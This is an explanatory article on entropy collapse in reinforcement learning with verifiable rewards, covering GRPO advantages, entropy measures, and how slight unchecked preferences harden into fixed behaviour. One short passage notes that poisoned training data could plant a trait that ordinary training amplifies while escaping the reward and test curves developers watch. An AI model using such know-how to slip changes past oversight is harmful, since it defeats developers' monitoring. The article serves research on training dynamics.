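# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and how it turns slight preferences into fixed behaviour

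## Background: rewards a program can check, and what policy entropy measures

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model writes several responses to each task, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes responses like the right ones more likely. The model's output usually becomes much less random during training, especially in the early steps. Researchers call a rapid drop in this randomness entropy collapse.

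Training can also reduce randomness in parts of a response that the program doesn't check. Suppose that before training, a model restates the question in 55% of its answers and goes straight to the working in the other 45%. The program checks only the final number, so restating the question earns no reward in itself. After training, the model may still restate the question in 55% of its answers, or it may do so in 99%. When and why does the rate rise to 99%? It matters little whether a model restates questions, but the same process can act on a habit of guessing from surface clues, or on a behaviour that somebody planted in the model.

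### One problem, eight responses

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established method at the time, scored responses with a reward model, which is a second neural network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks a response and returns the reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The approach spread with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and is now the basis of most open reasoning models, according to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

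Suppose a model is being trained on the problem "What is 17 × 24?", whose reference answer is 408. The model is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. It defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the trainer draws each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns, so responses to the same prompt can differ. The trainer samples a group of eight responses, and the verifier extracts the final number from each and compares it with 408. In this example, three responses pass and five fail.

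The training algorithm then has to turn eight rewards into eight instructions. The most common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at first with a learned reward model. GRPO scores each response against the other responses in its group. The score is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In the example, three of the eight responses are correct, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. When $k$ of $G$ responses are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is $\sqrt{15}/8 \approx 0.484$ here. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong response gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero.

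The less common result in a group, correct or incorrect, always gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If only one response in eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, and each of the seven failures would get −0.38. If all eight were correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences in reward when a group's rewards are nearly equal, which matters for a trait that earns a slight bonus.

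### From advantages to an update

The trainer changes the parameters in the direction of the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains the formula's two factors separately. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The advantage sets how far to move, and whether to move along that direction or against it.

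GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, whether or not that token helped produce the right answer. If a correct response opens with "We need the product of 17 and 24", each token in that opening gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as the tokens that do the multiplication. In a long response, most tokens may not have helped.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the whole update for one group in a compact form. Write $\bar{s}_+$ for the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses, $\bar{s}_-$ for the same average over the wrong ones. With $\sigma$ as before, the update is then

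$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The direction is a contrast between correct and wrong responses. It pushes up any feature that is more common among the correct ones, whatever the reason. The factor $\sigma$ is 0.484 in the example, close to its maximum of 0.5, which it reaches when the group is evenly split. It is zero when the responses are all correct or all wrong.

Two further devices restrain the update. The first is clipping, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for trainers that take several steps on one batch of responses. Clipping compares a token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. Once the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removes the incentive for further change in the favoured direction. For example, if a token has a positive advantage and was sampled with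 probability 0.50, its own term stops pushing its probability up in that batch once the probability passes 0.60. However, clipping puts no hard limit on the ratio itself (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026).

The second device is the KL penalty, a term that lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Many RLVR set-ups now omit this penalty, as Lambert notes, and their objectives then have no term that depends on the starting model.

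### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is. For a single choice among options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. A 50/50 choice between two options has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two options. A 55/45 choice has 0.688 nats, so a slight preference lowers entropy very little. A 99/1 choice has 0.056 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely options, which is 2.00 for the 50/50 choice, 1.99 for 55/45 and 1.06 for 99/1.

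Policy entropy applies this measure to the whole model. At every position in a response the model has a distribution over possible next tokens, and that distribution has an entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, average it over the positions in each response and over the prompts in the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

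$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{D}) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

The length of the response is $|y|$. In practice, the average is computed on each batch of prompts during training, and its fall towards zero is called entropy collapse. A policy entropy of zero would mean the model gives the same response to a prompt every time.

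### Traits, tilts and log-odds

From here on, a trait is a recognisable property of a response that the verifier does not check. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a more general definition, based on a scoring function that assigns a number to any pair of prompt and response. The trait level is the average score over the model's responses. If the score is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, the trait level is the share of sampled responses that show the trait, or the trait rate. The paper uses the term hitchhiking when a trait that the reward does not explicitly target grows or shrinks because training moves probability between responses.

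A tilt is a slight preference for a trait, such as a trait rate of 55% where 50% would be neutral. A tilt hardens when the trait rate rises to near 100%.

Whether a slight preference becomes fixed depends in part on the reward gap, which is the average reward of responses with the trait minus the average reward of responses without it. A gap can exist even though the verifier never examines the trait. If four responses in the earlier group of eight restate the question, and two of these are correct against one of the other four, the gap is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The advantages of the four restating responses sum to 2 × 1.29 − 2 × 0.77 ≈ +1.03, and those of the other four to −1.03, so the update from this group favours restating the question. The gap may be due to chance, in which case the next group is as likely to favour not restating it. But if restating the question helps the model get the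 sum right, the updates add up over many groups.

To follow such pushes over a training run, it helps to express the trait rate $p$ as log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Rates of 50%, 55% and 99% have log-odds of 0, 0.2 and 4.6 respectively. A language model assigns each option a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Log-odds are the more useful scale because the gradient moves the logits, and for a choice between two options the difference between the logits is exactly the log-odds.

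The one-parameter prompt in Bay and Yearick's analysis makes this precise. Its parameter $\theta$ is the log-odds of a correct answer, but the same algebra applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for a response with the trait and $-p$ for a response without it. The update multiplies each gradient by the response's advantage and averages over the group. Because the advantages sum to zero, $p$ drops out, leaving the summed advantage of the responses with the trait, divided by the group size. In the example this is 1.03/8 ≈ 0.13, so the log-odds move by 0.13 times the learning rate (the step size that the trainer sets). The same eight responses with the same verdicts would move the log-odds by the same amount whether the trait rate $p$ were 55% or 99%.

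Measured in percentage points, equal steps look very unequal:

| Trait rate | Log-odds | Entropy of the choice (nats) | Gain from a step of 0.1 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 2.5 points |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.688 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.325 | 0.86 points |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.056 | 0.09 points |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.008 | 0.01 points |

When a trait rises from 55% to 99%, its log-odds increase by 4.4, so the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 81. At 99%, the log-odds may still be rising as fast as before even though the percentage barely changes, and each step increases the change in log-odds needed to return to 55%.

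### What a verifier leaves unchecked

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information about a response that may run to thousands of tokens. The verifier for 17 × 24 only checks whether the final answer is 408. It does not check the response's length, tone, language or method of multiplication, or whether the written working supports the answer. Gupta and Joshi observe that rewarding the correctness of the final answer is already a choice, since a correct answer can come from flawed steps.

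Dymetman (2026) shows mathematically in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when a problem has more than one acceptable response, infinitely many policies earn the maximum expected reward of 1. These include a policy that always produces the same correct response, one that spreads its probability over all the correct responses in the original model's proportions, and everything in between. Two policies that always answer correctly therefore earn the same reward even if one restates the question 55% of the time and the other 99%. A KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy nearer to the reference model. Without one, any change in how often the model restates the question must come from the path that training takes, because both policies end with the same reward.

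Coding tasks have the same property. Passing the available unit tests is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) emphasises, and two programs that pass may differ in structure, readability or how they handle inputs that no test covers. A developer can add further checks, for instance on output format. But somebody has to think of each property beforehand, and much of the appeal of RLVR is that calculating the reward takes little computation.

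Developers can also easily be mistaken about what a verifier ignores. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, a checker that compares strings of characters may accept one of "1/2" and "0.5" and reject the other, although the two are equal. The developer may regard notation as a matter of style while the program rewards one form and not the other. Errors of this kind are the usual worry about RLVR. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that higher reward reflects progress on the intended task only when the verifier judges correctness reliably. Traits that the verifier doesn't check raise a separate problem, because they can become fixed even when the verifier makes no errors.

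For the same reason, unchecked traits are an attractive target for anyone able to tamper with the training data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates that RLVR can be attacked through poisoned data. An attack that lowered the model's accuracy would show up in the reward curve and the test scores, which developers watch, but a change in an unchecked trait might not affect either. The attacker might need to introduce only a slight preference, if ordinary training then strengthened it into fixed behaviour.

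## The drop in entropy during training and its cause

Most of the entropy loss in RLVR happens in the first few hundred updates. Cui and colleagues measured the loss in 11 base models, which had no further tuning after pre-training. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math). They trained the models on maths and coding problems with GRPO and similar algorithms, without a KL penalty or any other term that would hold entropy up. They also discarded any group in which the verifier gave every response the same verdict.

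Entropy fell steeply at first and then slowly towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose steeply and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, these figures had reached 94% and 93%.

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters. Its entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped most sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. They also tested whether reusing data caused the collapse. GRPO usually makes several updates on each batch of responses, so the later updates train on text generated by a slightly older policy. Entropy collapsed in much the same way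 with one update per batch as with eight.

Reusing each batch for several updates appears to speed up the collapse. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with one, two and four updates per batch, and its final entropy was 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018 nats. Xu and colleagues' two curves may look so similar because their single-update runs used a learning rate almost three times as high, whereas Jin and colleagues kept the other settings fixed. Jin and colleagues also found that a narrower range of training problems lowered the final entropy. With one update per batch, it was 0.118 nats for about 17,000 problems and 0.02 to 0.03 for 616.

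### A law that links entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one simple curve describes how accuracy rises as entropy falls:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on the validation problems, $\mathcal{H}$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. At zero entropy the formula gives $R = b - a$, which is the highest accuracy the model can reach if it stays on the curve.

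Suppose that $a$ is 30 percentage points and $b$ is 75. A model would then score 20.3% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 34.5% at 0.3 nats, and 45%, its ceiling, at zero. The first drop of 0.3 nats adds 14.2 points and the second adds 10.5. The gain per nat therefore shrinks somewhat as entropy falls, but progress stalls mainly because entropy runs out.

The fit is good enough to forecast accuracy later in training. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the two constants to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve under three different training algorithms, which suggests that the constants depend more on the model and the data than on the algorithm. Both constants also changed smoothly with model size.

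The same researchers warn that the law is not universal. It applies to training without any intervention to preserve entropy, and other groups who started from different models, or trained on responses from another policy, saw different patterns. Even a close fit can't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy, because both change quickly early in training and slowly later, and any two quantities that do so will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other.

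Experiments that control entropy suggest that it doesn't have to fall for accuracy to rise. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below the model's starting value of 0.366 nats. Entropy dropped sharply, recovered and then hovered around that value, yet accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition kept rising and passed that of ordinary GRPO. The run with the bonus ended with an average accuracy of 45.4% across five maths benchmarks and an entropy of 0.309 nats, while the comparable run without it ended at 45.0% and 0.018 nats.

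*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training methods ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, and its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. The law seems to describe how ordinary training proceeds, and a model can apparently reach the same accuracy in other ways.

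### Why entropy falls

The cause becomes visible at a single position in a response. There, the softmax function turns the logit $z_a$ of each candidate token $a$ into a probability:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Raising one logit makes that token more probable and all the others less probable. Differentiating the entropy with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\,\big(\ln \pi(a) + \mathcal{H}\big)$$

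Entropy is minus the average log-probability, so the bracket measures how far the token's log-probability lies above the average for that position. Raising the token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$ and increases entropy if it is below.

An update changes all the logits a little. Adding up the effects gives the first-order change in entropy:

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\ln \pi(a) + \mathcal{H}\big)\,\Delta z_a = -\text{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

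The covariance is positive when the update tends to raise the logits of tokens that are already probable. Cui and colleagues, who adapted this result from a derivation by Jiacai Liu, then worked out $\Delta z_a$ for two kinds of training. Under the plain policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$, the average change in a token's logit is $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $A(a)$ is the token's advantage. The factor $\pi(a)$ appears because the trainer samples probable tokens more often. The entropy change is therefore

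$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

The natural policy gradient is a variant that rescales each update according to how much it would change the model's output distribution. The rescaling cancels the factor $\pi(a)$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ A(a)\big)$$

Developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it takes too much computation, but its formula is easier to interpret. Under the natural gradient, entropy falls when more probable tokens have higher advantages.

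Take a position with three possible tokens, whose probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.802 nats, so the dividing line is $e^{-0.802} \approx 0.45$. Now suppose that the verifier gives a reward of 1 to responses with the common token and 0 to the rest. The average reward is 0.7, so the three advantages (here without GRPO's division by the standard deviation) are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. If only responses with the rarest token earn the reward, the average is 0.1 and the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formulas give the following changes:

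| | Common token (0.7) rewarded | Rare token (0.1) rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | +0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 |
| Logit changes, plain gradient | +0.021, −0.014, −0.007 | −0.007, −0.002, +0.009 |
| Entropy change, plain gradient | −0.0099 | +0.0032 |
| Logit changes, natural gradient | +0.03, −0.07, −0.07 | −0.01, −0.01, +0.09 |
| Entropy change, natural gradient | −0.031 | +0.015 |

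Rewarding the common token lowers entropy and rewarding the rare one raises it, whichever gradient the trainer uses. The approximation is close. For the natural gradient, recalculating the entropy from the new probabilities gives changes of −0.0315 and +0.0151.

The increase in entropy doesn't last if the reward stays the same. Under the natural gradient, the rare token's probability grows while the probabilities of the other two keep their ratio of 7 to 2. Entropy peaks at 0.993 nats when the rare token reaches a probability of 37%. From then on, the token lies above the dividing line and each step lowers entropy. Entropy returns to its starting value when the token's probability reaches about 68%, then continues towards zero.

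For entropy to fall throughout training, rewards must go mostly to what the model already tends to write. Cui and colleagues found that they do, with a covariance that was large early in training and later shrank but stayed positive. It was also larger for easy prompts than for hard ones. The model's most likely answer to an easy problem is usually right, so the verifier rewards what the model would probably have written anyway, whereas on a hard problem that answer is often wrong.

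### A few tokens with large effects

The covariance is very unevenly spread over tokens. Cui and colleagues gave each token in a batch a score, which is the difference between its log-probability and the batch average, multiplied by the difference between its advantage and the batch average. The mean of these scores is the covariance. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, they were distributed as follows:

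| Tokens with the highest scores | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All tokens | 0.003 |

The top 0.02% of tokens, or two in every ten thousand, contribute about 0.0011 to the overall mean of 0.003, roughly a third. The table also implies that the bottom half averages about −0.146, since the top half averages 0.152 and the whole batch averages 0.003. By this estimate, the first update contains large pushes in both directions that almost cancel, and the fall in entropy comes from the small remainder.

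The highest scores must come almost entirely from improbable tokens in wrong responses, although the usual description of the theorem suggests probable tokens in correct ones. A log-probability can't be above zero, so it can exceed the batch average by at most about the policy entropy. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65. A token in a correct response could therefore score 5.65 only if the policy entropy were above 2 nats, and models of this kind usually start well below 1. For improbable tokens in wrong responses, log-probability and advantage are both below average, so the product of the two differences is positive. The update makes these tokens even rarer, which also lowers entropy.

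### How well the theorem fits measured changes

Cui and colleagues tested the theorem by training Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch and treating each whole response as a single action. They plotted the covariance next to the measured fall in entropy, and both curves started high, declined and settled at a low level. This similarity is weak evidence, because many quantities follow the same pattern during training.

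Jin and colleagues made a stricter comparison by calculating the rank correlation between the covariance and the fall in entropy, both recorded at every step. This correlation is 1 if ranking the steps by either quantity gives the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Under the theorem, it should be clearly positive. With one update per batch, it was −0.04 for the plain-gradient formula and −0.05 for the natural-gradient formula. With four updates per batch, it was −0.08 for both.

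They suspect that the optimizer is responsible. The derivation assumes that each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of its past gradients. The logits may therefore move quite differently from what the theorem assumes.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. The paper compares estimated and measured entropy changes at individual token positions in three models. Cui and colleagues' estimate had rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 with the measured changes. The paper's own formula, which accounts for each position's entropy, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.72.

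They blame the way the covariance estimate pools positions. The theorem compares a token's log-probability with the average at the same position, but the estimate compares it with an average over the whole batch, which hides how the effect of rewarding a token depends on the entropy at its position. For example, at a position with an entropy of 0.7 nats, a token counts as rare if its probability is below about 0.50, so rewarding a token with a probability of 0.4 raises entropy. At a position with an entropy of 2 nats, the threshold is 0.14, so rewarding a token with the same probability lowers entropy.

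Pooling seems the better explanation, because the formula from Hao and colleagues also assumes simple gradient steps yet fits far better. If they used an adaptive optimizer, as is standard, the optimizer can't account for most of the mismatch. Noise may also have weakened the correlations that Jin and colleagues found, since entropy varies from batch to batch with the prompts. Those correlations test whether the covariance predicts small changes in entropy at single steps, and a covariance that is slightly positive on average could still explain a decline over hundreds of steps.

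These tests therefore support the theorem more strongly than the batch-wide estimate of it. All these derivations still assume that each position has its own independent logits. But in a real network all positions share the same parameters, so an update at one position also changes the probabilities at others.

### The part played by correct responses

Jin and colleagues conclude that the main driver of the collapse is tokens with positive advantages, which are the tokens in correct responses when rewards are right-or-wrong. They reason that a positive advantage makes the sampled token more probable and the unsampled ones less so. Since most sampled tokens are already probable, this makes them more probable still. A negative advantage has the opposite effect.

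To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with zero or positive advantages in one run, and only on tokens with zero or negative advantages in another. The final entropy was 0.015 nats in the first run and 0.884 in the second, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO. Maths accuracy roughly doubled in both runs, from 20% to between 42% and 43%, so the difference in entropy isn't due to one model failing to learn.

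*UloRL* (2025) argues for a narrower cause, which is overtraining on tokens the model has already mastered. These are tokens in correct responses whose probability exceeds a high threshold. In three models, entropy gradually fell under ordinary training but rose when the updates excluded these tokens.

These experiments show that correct responses matter a great deal, but the argument about sampling is incomplete. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derived the effect of a single sampled token with probability $p$ and advantage $A$:

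$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx \eta A\left[-p\,(\ln p + \mathcal{H}) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2\,\big(\ln \pi(v) + \mathcal{H}\big)\right]$$

The first term in the bracket is the effect of changing the sampled token's own logit. The sum covers the other effects, which are the same whichever token the trainer samples. Zhang and colleagues call the whole change, excluding the learning rate, the token's entropy polarity.

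In the example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the bracket is −0.141 for the common token, +0.332 for the middle one and +0.321 for the rare one. Rewarding one sample of the rare token therefore raises entropy more than twice as much as rewarding one sample of the common token lowers it, but the common token is sampled seven times as often. Multiplying each effect by the token's probability gives −0.099, +0.066 and +0.032, which add to zero, apart from rounding.

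If every token had the same positive advantage, the average effect on entropy would be zero to first order. Sampling mostly probable tokens therefore isn't enough to lower entropy. By the covariance theorem, those tokens must also have higher advantages than the others. They usually do, because correct responses contain more of what the model already favoured. Training only on correct responses also stops the model from learning to avoid its confident mistakes, which would raise entropy.

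Hao and colleagues sort the updates into four kinds, according to the probability of the token and the verdict on the response:

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Probable token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Improbable token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The researchers tested each cell by intervening on 10% of its tokens, counting tokens with a probability above 0.8 as probable and those below 0.2 as improbable. They removed these tokens from the update in cells where the theory predicts a fall in entropy, and doubled their weight in cells where it predicts a rise. All four interventions left entropy higher than under standard GRPO, as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect.

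The table also shows that updates on wrong responses raise entropy overall, but those that suppress improbable tokens lower it. A focus on positive advantages leaves these updates out, and one comparison by Jin and colleagues suggests that they matter. Blocking updates on a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.058. Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on the same proportion of tokens but chooses them for high covariance, raised it to 0.209. Given how the covariance scores work, the high-covariance tokens probably include many improbable ones from wrong responses.

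Xu and colleagues added up the estimated effects on entropy of all the tokens in each update and called the result entropy flow. The updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it, so the net flow was strongly negative during the first 50 steps, when entropy fell fastest, and approached zero as entropy levelled off. They calculated the flow from a first-order formula, so this match shows that the formula is consistent with the collapse, but it isn't an independent measurement of the cause.

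Much of the useful learning also comes from the updates that lower entropy. Zhang and colleagues trained one model only on updates that their formula predicted would raise entropy, and another only on those predicted to lower it. The first model kept its entropy but earned less reward, while the second improved quickly and then lost the ability to explore. Connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first" were common among the updates that raised entropy, while "find", "product" and "final" were common among those that lowered it.

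### From tokens to traits

A response either has a trait or lacks it, so the theorem takes a simple form for a trait. If the trait rate is $p$ and training changes its log-odds by a small amount $\Delta$, the entropy of the choice changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -p(1-p)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)\Delta$$

The logarithm is the trait's current log-odds, which is positive above 50% and negative below it. Suppose a model restates the question in 55% of its responses and earns slightly more reward when it does. The more common option then has the higher advantage, so entropy falls from the first step and the preference grows. The fall is hard to see at first because a step of 0.1 in log-odds lowers the entropy of the choice by only about 0.005 nats at a trait rate of 55%, compared with about 0.020 nats at 90%.

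If restating the question earns no extra reward on average, both options have the same advantage. The covariance is then zero, so the theorem predicts no change. If the preference still hardens, the cause must be something this average leaves out, such as chance differences between groups or a link with other features of the response.

When training rewards a rare trait, the model first becomes less predictable. At a trait rate of 10%, the entropy of the choice between showing the trait and not showing it is 0.325 nats, and raising the trait's log-odds by 0.1 adds about 0.020 nats. Entropy peaks at 0.693 nats when the trait rate reaches 50%, then falls. At a trait rate of 90%, it is back at 0.325 nats, even though the trait is now nine times as common as it was at the start.

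## Why average entropy says little about a single trait

Training software usually records policy entropy, which is an average over every token the model writes. A choice that the model makes once in a long response hardly affects this average, so the entropy curve is a poor way to tell whether that choice is becoming fixed.

Three kinds of entropy are easy to confuse. Token entropy, called policy entropy in earlier sections, is the average uncertainty of next-token choices. Answer entropy measures how much the final answers to one problem vary over many sampled responses. Trait entropy is the entropy of a single yes-or-no property, such as whether a response restates the question, so it can't exceed 0.693 nats.

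Suppose a model writes 32 responses to "What is 17 × 24?" All of them give 408, half restate the question, and the wording varies. Answer entropy is zero, and the entropy of the trait, restating the question, is 0.693 nats. Token entropy depends mostly on the wording and might be 0.3 nats. If training made the model restate the question every time, trait entropy would fall to zero, but the other two might barely change.

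### A small share of a large total

By the chain rule of entropy, the uncertainty of a whole response is the sum of the average uncertainties at its successive tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens at 0.3 nats per token therefore carries about 300 nats. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* uses the same rule to divide this total by correctness and solution strategy. For a trait $T$ with trait rate $p$, the division is

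$$H(Y) = H(T) + p\,H(Y \mid T=1) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid T=0)$$

Here $Y$ is the whole response and $H(T)$ is the trait entropy. The other two terms are the uncertainty that remains among responses with the trait and among responses without it.

If the trait rate rises from 50% to 100% and nothing else changes, the total falls by 0.693 nats out of 300, or 0.23%. Ordinary variation between batches of prompts could easily hide a change of that size. Token entropy can also move a long way while the trait stays put, or rise while the trait hardens:

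| What happens in a 1,000-token response | Trait entropy (nats) | Total (nats) | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait hardens and nothing else changes | 0.693 → 0 | 300 → 299.3 | 0.300 → 0.299 |
| The trait stays at 50% and other choices become nearly certain | 0.693 → 0.693 | 300 → 20 | 0.300 → 0.020 |
| The trait hardens and other choices become 10% more uncertain | 0.693 → 0 | 300 → 329 | 0.300 → 0.329 |

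A trait accounts for more of the entropy when the model chooses it afresh many times. If the model made an independent 50/50 choice between "we" and "I" in each of 40 sentences, those choices would contribute 27.7 nats, about 9% of the total.

A trait can also change average entropy through the text that comes with it. Suppose restating the question adds 50 tokens, which are almost certain because the model is copying them. Token entropy then averages about 0.286 nats in responses that restate the question and 0.300 in the others. If the share of responses that restate it rises from 55% to 99%, the average falls by about 0.006 nats, ten times the direct effect. A trait that leads into more varied text would instead raise the average as it became fixed, so the direction of the curve also doesn't show whether this is happening.

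### Token entropy up, answer entropy down

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared five models trained by RLVR with the models they started from. They sampled 32 responses to each problem in five maths benchmarks and averaged the results:

| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
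| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Answer entropy fell in all five models, but token entropy rose in ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B. Both were trained with methods that keep token entropy up, so their token-entropy curves would have looked healthy. Of the two 7B models, which share a starting model, Skywork-OR1-7B has lower token entropy but slightly higher answer entropy.

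Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may raise token entropy by adding points where the model has to choose. That fits DAPO-32B, whose responses more than tripled in length, but not ProRL-1.5B, whose token entropy rose while its responses became shorter. Multiplying token entropy by response length gives a rough total per response. This total rose from about 260 to 1,450 nats for DAPO-32B while its answers became much more uniform, and fell by about a quarter for ProRL-1.5B.

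These results show that a property of the whole response can become much more uniform while token entropy rises. Part of the fall in answer entropy comes from improvement, since responses that reach the correct answer agree with one another. The verifier checks only the final answer, so the results don't show that an unchecked trait becomes fixed.

### Near-zero entropy with choices left

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, by contrast, training methods ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. The study used six methods to train Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on the same 8,000 problems. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies but the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks, 27.8%. KL-Cov kept more entropy and averaged 23.4%, yet it was the most accurate method at 7 billion parameters, with 35.7%.

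Although GTPO's entropy fell almost to zero, it scored only 2.8 points below ordinary GRPO on MATH500 with the smaller model and 0.8 points below with the larger one.

The same study grouped valid correct solutions by core strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies per problem. After GTPO, this number was still 83.7% of its starting value in the smaller model and 85.9% in the larger one, even though both models had lost almost all their token entropy. This is possible because a choice among strategies accounts for little entropy. Choosing among five equally likely strategies has an entropy of only 1.61 nats, while a 1,000-token response at 0.02 nats per token has a total of 20 nats.

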